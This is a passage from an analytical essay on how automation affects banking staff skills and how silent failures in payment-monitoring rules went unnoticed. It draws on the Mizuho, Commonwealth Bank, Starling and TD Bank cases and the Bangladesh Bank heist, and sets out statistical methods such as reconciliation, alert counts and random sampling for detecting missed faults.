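By the close of trading on 24 August, BNY Mellon could not calculate values for the funds of about 66 clients, according to *BNY Mellon to pay $3 million after Massachusetts probe of funds glitch*. Global Custodian reported that First Trust, a fund manager, found errors of more than 1% in the values of some of its funds. Massachusetts officials later blamed BNY Mellon's lack of a backup plan for late and inconsistent information about the funds. InvestmentNews' *BNY Mellon agrees to pay Massachusetts $3 million over computer glitch* puts the number of funds at more than 1,000.

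This finding was about planning and does not show whether the bank's staff had forgotten how to value a fund. Even people who value funds by hand every day would struggle to value more than 1,000 in an evening if nobody had planned who would do what.

Mizuho Bank in Japan had a larger failure in March 2011, which the Special Investigating Committee on System Failures' *Investigation Report* (2011) describes hour by hour. After that month's earthquake, one account received more donation transfers than the bank's overnight run could process for a single account. The run stopped at 10:07 p.m. on 14 March. The bank suspended it to open branches the next morning, and staff then had to operate the rest of the run by hand.

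The manual work caused many further failures. On 17 March staff deleted data they still needed along with unneeded data, and identifying and rebuilding what was lost took 16 hours. Branches had entered some delayed transfers separately, so the bank had to cancel those entries to avoid sending the money twice. Between 15 and 23 March, about 1.2 million transfers did not go out on time. While cash machines were restricted, branches also paid some customers more than they had in their accounts, and at the end of April the bank had still not recovered about ¥390 million.

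The committee attributed the continuing delays to human error and too little processing time. But this doesn't prove that the staff had once been better at the work. They were under great pressure, doing by hand a volume of work that the bank had designed for machines.

An outside committee found that Mizuho's staff had had too little training in recovery. The bank quotes this finding in its report on the causes of its 2021 system failures, *株式会社みずほ銀行におけるシステム障害にかかる原因究明・再発防止について* (2021). By then Mizuho had a new core system called MINORI, and it had eight failures that affected customers between February and September. Late on 11 March, a part in a storage device failed, and staff needed almost seven hours to restore the servers. They then did not follow the right recovery procedure in the foreign-exchange system, so 263 transfers to other Japanese banks missed the deadline on 12 March, according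 to the report.

Japan's banking regulator, the Financial Services Agency, found in *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc* (2021) that Mizuho's leaders had wrongly believed the MINORI system was running stably. They had moved away people the system needed and cut spending on its maintenance. The regulator considered this one reason the IT department had become less able to handle early signs of failure and recover from them. It also found that the bank had not sufficiently tested its emergency preparations through drills and training.

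These findings concern IT staff, not payments clerks, and Mizuho seems to have lost skill mainly because it moved skilled staff elsewhere. But Bainbridge's point about training still applies. When a system seems to work well, managers have a reason to spend less on training the people who would have to step in if it failed.

### How exceptions can build skill

Automation can also make clerks better at difficult cases. In an invented example, a bank processes 2,000 payments a day, of which 20 are difficult. At first, ten clerks handle them all. The bank then automates 1,800 of the easy payments and keeps two clerks for the rest. Each clerk now handles an average of ten difficult payments a day, up from two.

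| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that people handle each day | 2,000 | 200 |
| Difficult payments among them | 20 | 20 |
| Clerks | 10 | 2 |
| Payments per clerk | 200 | 100 |
| Difficult payments per clerk | 2 | 10 |

Each remaining clerk now sees five times as many difficult payments and has twice as long for each item. If people improve at difficult payments by doing them, these two clerks should become experts. If the bank had kept all ten clerks, they would have more time for each difficult payment but no more practice, because each would still see only two a day.

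To improve, the clerks also need to find out whether they were right. A clerk who repairs a payment usually learns soon whether it went through, and someone who resolves a mismatched trade can check whether it settled, but a sanctions analyst who wrongly releases a payment may never hear about it. Specialisation is therefore more likely to improve repairs than compliance reviews.

Some difficult cases also require knowledge of easy ones. To decide whether a fee is wrong, a clerk has to know what the other firm normally charges, and may have learned this from hundreds of trades with nothing wrong. A specialist who lacks this knowledge might become quick at fixing familiar problems but still misjudge a new one.

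When the software fails, two experts can't replace it, even if they have forgotten nothing. If each can process 200 ordinary payments a day, as before, they will complete only 400 of the 2,000. Mizuho's 2011 failure may have been partly due to a similar shortage of people.

### What would measure the change

No published study directly measures how the skill of settlement staff changes when routine cases disappear. Their error rates can't measure this change, because the cases left after automation are harder on average.

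A bank could find out whether automation builds or erodes its staff's skill by giving them the same kinds of test before it automates and at intervals afterwards. One test would use difficult exceptions with known answers. Another would mix ordinary transactions with a few faulty ones, to see whether staff can still recognise normal ones. In a third, staff would complete some transactions without the software. If specialisation builds skill, scores on the difficult exceptions should rise, especially among clerks who see the most of them. Scores on the other two tests should fall if lack of practice erodes skill. Both changes could happen in the same department, and averaging the three scores would hide them.

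The bank should also compare offices that automate at different times. Otherwise it might mistake the effect of a new deadline or a busy year for a change in skill. It would need to test recent recruits separately, since they have no manual experience to forget. It would also need to keep testing people who move to other jobs, because if the weakest clerks leave after automation, the average score of those who remain may rise even if nobody has improved.

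### Ways to keep the skill

Banks where people still handle some ordinary transactions could rotate clerks between those and exceptions. But rotation can also prevent expertise from developing. The committee that investigated Mizuho in 2021 found that the bank moved its technology staff too often for them to build up knowledge (Umekawa, 2021, *Mizuho's system failures caused by corporate culture, third-party probe says*). This suggests that payments clerks should stay in each job long enough to learn it and return to it before they forget, though it does not show how often a bank should rotate them.

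Drills are the remedy that Mizuho's investigators and its regulator came closest to recommending. In its June 2021 report, Mizuho planned exercises in which several departments and suppliers would respond to failures across more than one system. It also planned exercises on real equipment by February 2022, and training in which staff would work out how a failure affects customers instead of only confirming the steps of a procedure. It would record the skills and experience of the people who knew MINORI so it could assign them where they were needed.

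Four more failures followed in August and September, before the deadline for the exercises on real equipment. The Financial Services Agency found that the June measures had not covered some of the causes. These failures provide little evidence about whether drills work, because the bank had barely begun them.

Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, and concludes that training for emergencies should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that drills should concentrate on thinking skills. In a settlement department, clerks might practise working out which trades have settled when the usual screen is blank. Practice in typing payments into the backup screen would still help, given what happened at Citigroup, but it would not prepare clerks to work out the status of trades.

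Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. In the example above, each of the two clerks could take 20 of the 1,800 automated payments a day, which would take an hour at three minutes per payment. If each payment had ten fields and the clerks typed as accurately as people did in the medical studies, they would also enter about one field wrong a day between them.

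The bank could avoid these errors by having clerks prepare the payments without sending them. The software would prepare and send its own version, and the clerk would compare the two. The clerk would get prompt feedback, which Bainbridge considers necessary for learning, and the bank would have a record of how well its staff do the work unaided. Choosing the payments at random would let clerks see the full range of normal business. No one knows how many payments a clerk would need to prepare to stay in practice, but a bank could find out by assigning different numbers of payments to different teams and testing the teams a year later.

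The accounting firm's experience is a reason to make such practice compulsory. Before the firm gave up the program, it relied on one trained employee, optional courses and optional explanations. The employee left, and the others saw little reason to study work that the program did correctly. They improved after they had to solve cases themselves and attend the courses, although by then they also no longer had the program to rely on.

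New recruits would probably benefit most from practicing on routine cases. A bank could have them prepare ordinary payments for their first few months and check their work against the software's version before they move to the exception queue. Managers may object that it makes no sense to pay people to repeat what software has already done. They may see no reason in the bank's results to change their minds while some staff still remember the manual work.

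## Failures that routing rules never flag

Practice can make reviewers better at judging the payments they see, but they can't tell from the queue how many faults the routing rule misses. A rule that misses none and one that misses hundreds a day can send them the same payments.

A routing rule may miss some items because even a sensible threshold lets some through. It may also miss them because of a silent failure, which is a fault in the rule or its data that stops the rule from flagging items and triggers no flag of its own. Several banks have had silent failures that lasted for years while their analysts worked through full queues.

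### Two explanations for a shorter queue

At the hypothetical bank that processes a million payments a day, reviewers open 30,000 flagged payments and find 90 of the 100 faults. If the queue shrinks to 20,000, customers may have started sending cleaner instructions, which would cut both faults and false alarms by a third. Alternatively, a software update may have stopped a third of the payments from reaching the rule, so they go through unchecked.

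| | Before | Cleaner instructions | A third of payments unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty payments a day | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Payments in the queue | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Faults in the queue | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Faults missed | 10 | 7 | 40 |

Either way, reviewers open 20,000 payments and find 60 faults, so precision stays at 0.3%. But the bank misses fewer faults than before with cleaner instructions, and four times as many with the faulty update. A manager who looks only at the queue would probably welcome both changes, since both save work.

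The exception rate is a poor guide to recall even when it hardly moves. If b is the share of payments that are faulty, r the rule's recall and g the share of sound payments that the rule flags, the exception rate is

f = b × r + (1 − b) × g

When faults are rare, almost all flags are false alarms. Of the bank's 30,000 flags, 29,910 are false alarms. If the rule stopped recognising faults but kept raising the same false alarms, the queue would shrink by only 90 payments, or 0.3%. Reviewers who normally find 90 faults a day would soon notice they were finding none, but a sanctions team that finds one true match a year would need several years to become suspicious.

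Firms and regulators often treat a falling exception rate as progress, and the SEC's rule for matching services pushes firms to remove manual steps. A falling rate often is progress, for instance when a stricter message format saves clerks from looking up missing bank codes. But to know whether it is, firms and regulators need information about the payments that went through unflagged.

### What a bank can learn from the payments it reviews

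Banks adjust their rules using the results of past reviews. If nearly all alerts of one kind turn out to be harmless, it makes sense to raise the threshold for them. But these results are much better evidence for raising a threshold than for lowering one, because reviewers see only the cases that the rules flagged.

Suppose a bank scores each payment from 0 to 100 and reviews those scoring 50 or more. After a year, it finds that payments scoring between 50 and 60 almost never contain a fault, so it raises the threshold to 60. If criminals then switch to a kind of payment that scores 40, the bank won't learn from its reviews that it should lower the threshold, because nobody reviews payments with that score.

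The bank can sometimes work out that its threshold is too high. If many payments scoring between 60 and 65 are faulty, many of those just below 60 probably are too. This inference assumes that faults become gradually less common as the score falls, so it fails when a new kind of fault scores low because the model can't detect it.

Retraining the model on reviewed payments can make the blind spot worse. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 small payments of a certain type each month, and 200 of them are fraudulent. At 1 in 1,000, they would be worth reviewing under the earlier cost formula, which set the threshold at 1 in 2,000. But the model gives them low scores, and reviewers see only 40, which an unrelated rule flagged. If those 40 are a fair sample, there is a 96% chance that none is fraudulent. Retraining would then add 40 examples suggesting that payments of this type are safe. If the bank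 also labels every unflagged payment as sound, the model learns from about 200 fraudulent payments mislabeled as sound.

Fraud victims correct some of these labels when they complain. Money laundering and sanctions breaches prompt few complaints, so models for those offences depend much more on what analysts happened to see.

### A third transaction code at Commonwealth Bank

A fix for an unrelated problem caused Commonwealth Bank of Australia to stop reporting tens of thousands of large cash deposits. This comes from a statement of facts that the bank agreed with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and attached to its *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

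In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them to an account at once. Banks in Australia must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC within ten business days. The bank's software found these deposits by searching for two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and produced the reports automatically. This rule selected deposits as any routing rule does, though it sent them to an agency rather than a reviewer. It worked when staff tested it at launch.

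In June 2012 the bank learned that its website was showing customers an error message after some cash deposits. To fix this, it introduced a third code, 5000, in November. Nobody added the code to the search, so for almost three years the software reported none of the large deposits that carried it. The bank missed the deadline for 53,506 reports on deposits worth A$624.7 million. Of these, 1,656 had links to money-laundering syndicates that the federal police investigated.

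The missing reports made up about 95% of those due for the machines but only 2.3% of the bank's roughly 2.3 million cash reports from that period. Anyone watching the bank's total would have seen nothing odd. Separate figures for the machines might have helped, but the bank had only 58 machines in November 2012 and was adding more, so it had no normal level to compare with. The machines' reports also never stopped completely, because if about 95% were missing, about 2,800 must still have gone out on time.

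On 7 August 2015 the bank sent AUSTRAC a report about suspicious activity that mentioned two large cash deposits at the machines. AUSTRAC could not find the two cash reports that should have accompanied it, and asked the bank about them four days later. AUSTRAC noticed the gap because it held two sets of records that should have agreed. The bank's analysts had presumably seen both deposits, but their task was to judge whether the deposits were suspicious, and they had no reason to check whether other software had reported them.

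The discovery did not change how the bank judged its monitoring. In July 2016 it concluded that, with its monitoring in place, the machines posed a low money-laundering risk. It noted that staff were reporting suspicious activity at the machines, and took this to mean that the monitoring was successfully identifying suspicious transactions. Those reports showed that the monitoring caught some suspicious transactions, but not what share of them it caught. The bank later admitted that its controls had not been adequate for the risk.

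### An empty field in 778,370 accounts

Commonwealth Bank had another silent failure at almost the same time, in its money-laundering monitoring software. Around 20 October 2012 the bank merged data from two systems, and an error left one field blank for 778,370 accounts. The monitoring rules depended on this field, which showed whether an account was personal or commercial, so for these accounts they did not work as intended for part or all of the next three years.

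A blank field in a payment instruction usually stops the payment, but this one kept accounts from being flagged because the rules relied on it. An account that was neither personal nor commercial presumably met no rule's conditions, so the software treated it like an account with nothing suspicious in it. Programmers could have made the software flag any account with no type, which would have sent analysts hundreds of thousands of alerts. Those alerts would have been a nuisance, but hard to overlook.

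The bank found the coding error itself in June 2014, after about 20 months. Within three months it had stopped the error from leaving more fields blank. But it took until October 2015 to fill in the existing blanks and restore the monitoring, and nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored.

Meanwhile, analysts dealt with about 234,000 alerts and filed more than 44,000 reports of suspicious activity between 2012 and 2017. The bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty for these two failures and other breaches.

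### Screening against 39 names out of 3,088

A setting in the sanctions-screening software at Starling Bank, a British bank, meant that individual customers were compared only with sanctioned people who had UK citizenship or residency. These were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK's list, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Starling had used the setting since July 2017, and its compliance staff discovered the problem on 30 January 2023. They found that the software had not produced any sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022.

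Seven months without an alert should have stood out. After correcting the setting, Starling rescreened about 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 per 1,000. The bank gained an average of about 1,600 customers a day between 2017 and 2023. At the same alert rate, a working screen would have raised about 20 alerts a day for new customers alone.

Starling produced no regular figures on the number of sanctions alerts and had no record of ever testing the screen. Staff who wondered about the number would have had little to compare it with, because the screen's setting had been wrong since about a year after the bank opened its first account. If the screen had never raised many alerts, staff may not have found it strange to see none.

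Most of the 48,000 alerts were probably false alarms, so the harm may have been small, but Starling could not have known that while its setting was wrong. The FCA mentions at least one sanctioned person who opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

The regulator noticed the effect of the setting almost two years before the bank found the cause. In March 2021 it told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although the bank had committed to much broader screening in its policy. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge. Some people at the bank therefore knew roughly what the screen covered and defended it as a deliberate choice, whereas the notice attributes the narrow coverage to a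 misconfiguration. Perhaps they did not know that the screen left out almost 99% of the names.

As Starling grew, its controls became less suitable even where nobody changed a setting. The bank had about 43,000 customers in 2017 and 3.6 million in 2023. Incoming cross-border payments rose from 385 to more than 1 million a year. Yet the bank rescreened its customers only every 14 days, as it had in its early years. It also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and did not screen all of its cross-border payments. When it reviewed nearly 4 million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts and found potential sanctions breaches.

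Adding a fictitious customer with the name of a sanctioned foreigner would have exposed the wrong setting within two weeks. The FCA fined Starling about £29 million for its weak controls and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed not to.

### Transactions that TD Bank chose not to monitor

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left most of its customers' transactions out of its automated monitoring for money laundering. It admitted this when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* explains that after about 2011 the software did not monitor domestic ACH transfers, the electronic payments that Americans use for wages and bills. It also left out most checks, transfers between accounts at the bank and many other types of transaction.

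Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions went unmonitored, so every automated alert that analysts saw came from the other 8%. The 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value.

Some exclusions from monitoring are reasonable. Few criminals launder money through a large employer's payroll, and prosecutors accept that the unmonitored transactions included lower-risk ones. But TD Bank did not systematically review its exclusions after 2008. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic ACH transfers to medium, largely because it did not monitor them. Staff proposed monitoring them, and an executive refused. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* describes the exclusions as intentional.

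The bank also switched off several rules for large cash transactions by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. In 2021 a group that claimed to trade in jewellery and precious metals began depositing cash, and over 13 months it paid more than $122 million into one account. The software raised no alerts about that account, although one of the disabled rules would have raised about 161.

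Branch employees noticed suspicious activity that the software missed. They sent head office two reports about the group's deposits, and they were blunter about another network, which laundered more than $470 million through the bank. When an employee asked how that network's purchases could not be money laundering, a colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". The team that read such reports was short of staff, and in August 2020 it began telling branches that they need not send more reports about certain customers, including this network, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank was comfortable with the activity. The bank had thus discouraged one of the few ways people could report transactions that its rules missed.

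New products created further gaps. TD Bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in April 2017 but did not put Zelle payments through its monitoring software until 2020. It then added them to two rules designed for bank wires, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so only someone who used nearly the whole monthly allowance within a week could have come close to triggering an alert. In 2021 the bank told the OCC that it monitored Zelle with these rules, without indicating how little they could catch.

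FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds more examples, though the bank has neither admitted nor denied those that go beyond its plea. An internal assessment in 2017 correctly recorded that the bank did not monitor domestic ACH transfers. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH transfers as monitored because the software did monitor the small share that were international. Nobody tested which transactions reached the software. In July 2023 the bank discovered that some wires to foreign countries carried the country code "US", so the rules for high-risk countries did not catch them. The error affected about 7% of outgoing international wires in June 2023, and the bank believed it might have been happening for ten years.

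TD Bank removed at least nine rules, and the Department of Justice found that the few changes it made to its rules almost always deliberately reduced the number of alerts. For high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. According to FinCEN, the bank's early adjustments focused on how many alerts led to reports and on avoiding false alarms. In 2017, reviewers validating the model recommended that the bank also focus on catching more real cases.

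The bank could have looked for those cases by testing just below its thresholds, and its managers understood why that mattered. In 2018 a senior compliance executive told a committee that another bank, evidently U.S. Bank, had got into trouble for stopping such tests. The executive assured the committee that TD Bank did a lot of this testing, but it had effectively stopped by the beginning of that year. Between 2018 and 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules. People who review alerts can easily see false alarms but have difficulty seeing misses, which may partly explain why the bank tested so little. The bank was also keeping its compliance budget flat, so managers had a reason to prefer fewer alerts whatever the evidence showed.

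The bank learned how large the gaps were when it began to replace the software. In the summer of 2023, it compared the two systems and found that the new one would monitor about $1 trillion more in wire transfers over five and a half months. "WOW, there is a significant difference", one senior manager wrote. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the extra alerts. Its executives saw at least four presentations on the difference by February 2024, but FinCEN found that the bank began to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

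### Thieves who corrected their payment orders

In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders that passed the checks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept its dollars. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the orders looked unusual in several ways, but the software let some of them through automatically.

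The hackers had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers and could send orders through SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages. On the morning of Thursday 4 February, New York time, they sent 35 orders totaling $951 million. All 35 lacked the name of the next bank in the payment chain, and the New York Fed rejected them. The hackers added the names and sent the orders again, and five went through, for $101 million.

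Format checks are designed for honest senders who want to get the message right. The rejection showed the thieves what they had to fix, just as it would have shown an honest customer. Their orders also had valid SWIFT authentication because they came from Bangladesh Bank's own system.

A person who knew Bangladesh Bank as a customer would probably have been suspicious. In the previous eight months, the bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none had been for an individual. Then 35 arrived in a few hours, mostly for payments to individuals. But the New York Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment. Staff saw only a few of about 2,000 transactions a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*. An official quoted there said the automatic scanners worked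 well against money laundering and sanctions breaches but would not stop fraudulent transfers.

The New York Fed stopped the other 30 orders. Fortune (2016) quotes a Bangladesh Bank official who asked afterwards, "If you stopped 30 transactions, why did you not stop the others?" Published answers to that question differ.

Das and Spicer give most weight to a coincidence involving the word "Jupiter", which appeared in the orders because the accounts in the Philippines were at a bank branch in Jupiter Street, as Eastern Eye's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* explains. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, both unrelated to the theft. The match led staff to look at the orders more closely, and a person familiar with the events called it a "total fluke".

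An automatic stop on the word "Jupiter" can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five orders that went through also contained it. The New York Fed sometimes checked payments for sanctions problems only after making them, so staff may have noticed the word too late to stop the first few. Business Standard reports the New York Fed's own account, in which it blocked the 30 orders because they had been flagged for review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* cites a Bangladesh Bank document that attributes the block to missing details about the recipients.

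Timing may also have mattered. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against the Philippine bank and others, puts all four payments to the Philippines between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. New York time, while the hackers went on resending orders until about 2 p.m., so the paid orders may have been among the first. The complaint also counts the orders differently, describing 36 original orders, one of them complete, and 34 that the hackers sent again.

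The fifth payment, $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, also failed by chance. The hackers had misspelled the word as "Fundation", and the receiving bank noticed the error and the unusual size of the payment and returned the money. In every version of these events, the thieves failed to get most of the $951 million because people took a second look at orders that had drawn attention for reasons other than suspected fraud.

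The reviewers could also use the orders they had stopped to find ones that had got through. On Thursday evening they sent Bangladesh Bank a question about 12 orders, and on Friday they asked about all 30, as well as four of the five payments that had already gone out. So reviewers can sometimes find missed items from a queue, if those items resemble the flagged ones and the reviewers can look them up. In this case the questions came too late, because it was the weekend in Bangladesh and the hackers had disabled the printer that normally printed incoming messages. Bank staff managed to print them at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday, some 40 hours after the first order.

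The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Cyber Efforts* (2016) announced closer monitoring of certain countries and types of transaction. That should make the same theft harder to repeat. But thieves who learn what the new rules flag can again send orders that satisfy them.

### Causes, duration and discovery

How a bank can respond to a failure depends on its cause. It can usually correct missing data or a wrong setting without much argument, although Commonwealth Bank took 16 months to restore its monitoring fully. Deutsche Bank Trust's Krayinvestbank payments involved both problems, with a missing SWIFT code and a filter set to exact matches. When the population of customers or products changes, there may be no error to find, because the rule still does what its designers intended. If managers chose to leave a category out, telling them about the omission may change nothing, as TD Bank's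 staff discovered. An adversary can look for a new gap after the bank closes the old one.

| Failure | Cause | How long it lasted | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank: code 5000 | Wrong setting | 2 years 10 months | AUSTRAC, when two reports were missing |
| Commonwealth Bank: blank account type | Missing input | Almost 3 years | The bank, after 20 months |
| Starling: 39 of 3,088 names | Wrong setting | 5½ years | A compliance review, almost two years after the regulator had questioned the coverage |
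| TD Bank: ACH transfers and checks | Left out by choice | About 13 years | Staff knew by 2012; a comparison with new software showed the scale in 2023 |
| TD Bank: cash rules switched off | Left out by choice | About 11 years | The bank had switched them off itself |
| TD Bank: Zelle payments | Changed population | Almost 6 years until a rule designed for Zelle | Staff, who warned managers repeatedly |
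| TD Bank: foreign wires coded "US" | Missing input | Possibly 10 years | The bank, in July 2023 |
| Bangladesh Bank theft | Adversary who satisfied the rule | About 40 hours | Bangladesh Bank staff, when they printed their messages |

These cases are a biased sample, because they became public only after a regulator punished a bank or a large sum disappeared. A bank that notices a wrong setting after a week and corrects it seldom has a reason to publicize it, so the table probably underrepresents short failures and those that banks find themselves. It also omits failures that nobody has found, some of which may have lasted longer than any listed. Most of the cases concern money laundering and sanctions, where regulators can impose large penalties and customers rarely complain. The durations therefore show how long such failures can last, but their average would be a poor guide to how long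 they usually last.

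## Checks that do not depend on the flags

Commonwealth Bank learned of its missing cash reports because AUSTRAC held a second set of records, and TD Bank saw the size of its gaps when it compared old software with new. A bank can make such comparisons without waiting for a regulator or a change of supplier. Some checks take one person a few minutes a day, but others, such as reading a random sample of unflagged payments, can take more staff than reviewing the exception queue.

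### Reconciling payments with scores

To reconcile, staff count the day's payments in a record that the routing software doesn't produce, such as the ledger of debits to customers' accounts, and compare that count with the number of payments the rule scored. At the invented bank, both counts should be one million. If a software update stops a third of the payments from reaching the rule, the second count drops to about 667,000, and staff can find the gap on the first day without reading any payments.

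Matching records item by item is safer than comparing totals, which can agree by accident, for instance if one payment goes missing and another appears twice. Commonwealth Bank of Australia told AUSTRAC that it began matching items in September 2017, two years after it found the missing reports. Staff listed the cash deposits of A$10,000 or more at its machines, matched each to a report and followed up any discrepancies every week. A month later the bank added a check that the reconciliation was working. It also began looking every week for accounts with a blank account type, the fault that had disabled its monitoring rules.

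The two records have to be independent. If staff had listed the deposits by searching for the same two transaction codes as the reporting software, they would have left out the same deposits, and the records would have matched despite the missing deposits. The machines' own count of the cash would be a better starting point.

Missing data is a common problem. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes a firm that used software to detect market abuse in its clients' trading. Some clients connected directly to an exchange, and for several years their orders never reached the software, although the firm believed they did. Comparing the number of orders at the exchange with the number in the software would have shown that some were missing.

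Reconciliation shows that an item reached the rule, but not that the rule handled it correctly. Another firm in the same newsletter bought software that raised an insider-dealing alert only when a large price move coincided with news. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the software could not raise any of these alerts for more than three years. All the trades reached the software, and a count of them would have looked normal. The firm discovered the problem when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

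### Monitoring the number of flags

Counting alerts would have exposed the missing news feed, because the count would have been zero. A bank can record how many flags each rule raises per day, compare the number with the volume of payments and investigate when the ratio leaves its usual range. This takes almost no work once someone has set it up. Starling agreed to track alert volumes and trends after its sanctions screen went seven months without an alert about an individual customer. The FCA calls these volumes and trends a critical indicator of whether screening works.

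A count of alerts reveals a failure sooner when the rule normally produces many of them. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 20 a day, roughly what Starling should have had from new customers, the probability of a day with none is about 2 in a billion. If they average one a month, the probability of three months with none is 5% even when nothing is wrong.

Partial failures are harder to see. At the invented bank, the daily number of flags would randomly vary by about 340 either way, even if every payment had the same 3% chance of a flag. If the rule no longer flagged any of the 90 faults but kept raising its false alarms, the drop would be too small to distinguish from that variation. Commonwealth Bank began monitoring its monthly number of cash reports in about February 2018, and found that it had filed between 60,000 and 80,000 a month since the previous August. Its earlier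 failure had left out about 1,600 reports a month on average, a shortfall that variation within that range would easily hide.

A faulty rule can also go unnoticed because it still produces good alerts. The FCA's newsletter describes a firm that wrote its own software to detect insider dealing in corporate bonds. The software was supposed to raise an alert if a bond's price moved sharply soon after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, the software raised no alert unless the firm also traded the bond on Wednesday. The fault lasted for years because the software raised alerts "in reasonable numbers and of good quality", some of which led to reports to the regulator. Counting alerts separately for frequently and rarely traded bonds might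 have revealed the fault, but someone would have had to think of separating them.

### Random samples of unflagged payments

Neither reconciliation nor flag counts can tell a bank how many faults its rule misses. To estimate this directly, the bank can draw unflagged payments at random and have people review them as thoroughly as if the rule had flagged them. If M payments went through unflagged, k of them are faulty and reviewers open n, the chance of finding at least one fault is approximately

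1 − (1 − n/M)^k

The invented bank has 970,000 unflagged payments a day, 10 of which are faulty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them that day, reviewers would have to open about 251,000 payments, more than eight times the number in the queue. At 1,000 payments a day, they would need about 290 days and 290,000 reviews for the same chance. The total is higher because they would be sampling from a much larger pool with the same proportion of faults.

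Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every faulty payment they open. If they catch only 70%, the 251,000 reviews become about 359,000. They might well do worse, because only one payment in 97,000 is faulty and people tend to miss rare targets.

A smaller sample with no faults proves little. If a share p of unflagged payments is faulty, the chance that n random reviews find nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. After 3,000 clean reviews, the bank can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of its unflagged payments are faulty. With 970,000 unflagged payments a day, that limit still allows 970 missed faults a day. With 90 faults in the queue, the rule's recall could be as low as 8%.

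Sampling works much better for systematic failures, where one cause affects many items, but reviewers also need to check whether the rule was applied to each item. If a third of payments bypass the rule, a reviewer who checks whether it scored each payment has a 96% chance of finding an unscored one among the first eight. Checking whether each payment is faulty would reveal almost nothing, because most of the payments that bypass the rule are still sound.

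Commonwealth Bank failed to file 2.3% of the cash reports it should have filed between November 2012 and September 2015. If staff had checked for a report on each of 130 reportable transactions, chosen at random from that whole period, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes each, the checks would have taken less than 11 hours. Staff would have had to draw the sample from a complete list of large cash transactions instead of from the reports, and notice when a report was missing. They would probably have needed a larger sample in the first few months, because the 2.3% is an average over a period in which the bank kept installing more machines.

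### Weighting the sample

A bank can improve its chances of finding a problem by sampling some groups of payments more heavily than others. About 95% of the reportable deposits at Commonwealth Bank's machines went unreported, so checking one random deposit at a machine would have been as likely to expose the problem as 130 checks across the whole bank.

Nobody knew beforehand to check the machines, but a bank can check a few items from every type of product. If it checks 10 payments from each of 50 types, 500 in all, it has at least a 95% chance of detecting a failure that affects 26% or more of the payments of a given type. The sample would include a new product that nobody had connected to the monitoring software, like Zelle at TD Bank. It would probably miss a fault that affects one payment in a thousand.

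Weighting by value makes a $1 million payment a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. This suits a bank that mainly wants to avoid large losses, but it is a poor way to look for sanctions breaches, which can be small. Deutsche Bank Trust's 61 payments to Krayinvestbank averaged about $4,500. The bank also has to decide whether to weight by the amount the customer requested or the amount it posted. Citigroup's $280 in stuck payments, which it posted as an $81 trillion credit, would almost never enter a sample weighted by the requested amount but would almost certainly enter one weighted by the posted amount. If an error makes the posted amount too small, weighting by that amount makes the payment less likely to be sampled.

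The bank can also concentrate its reviews on payments that score just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did until 2012. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to flag 10% of payments instead of 3% would catch seven of the ten missed faults, so those seven are among the 70,000 payments with the next-highest scores. Reviewing about 24,400 of these payments at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. That is about a tenth of the reviews needed when sampling from all unflagged payments, but it can't reveal a new kind of fraud that the model scores very low.

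| What the checker looks for | Share of the items sampled | Random checks for about a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty payment among all unflagged payments | 10 in 970,000 | 251,000 |
| A faulty payment just below the threshold | 7 in 70,000 | 24,400 |
| A missing report among all of Commonwealth Bank's large cash transactions | 2.3% | 130 |
| A payment that bypassed the rule after the faulty update | 33% | 8 |
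| A missing report among large deposits at Commonwealth Bank's machines | 95% | 1 |

### What supervisors ask for

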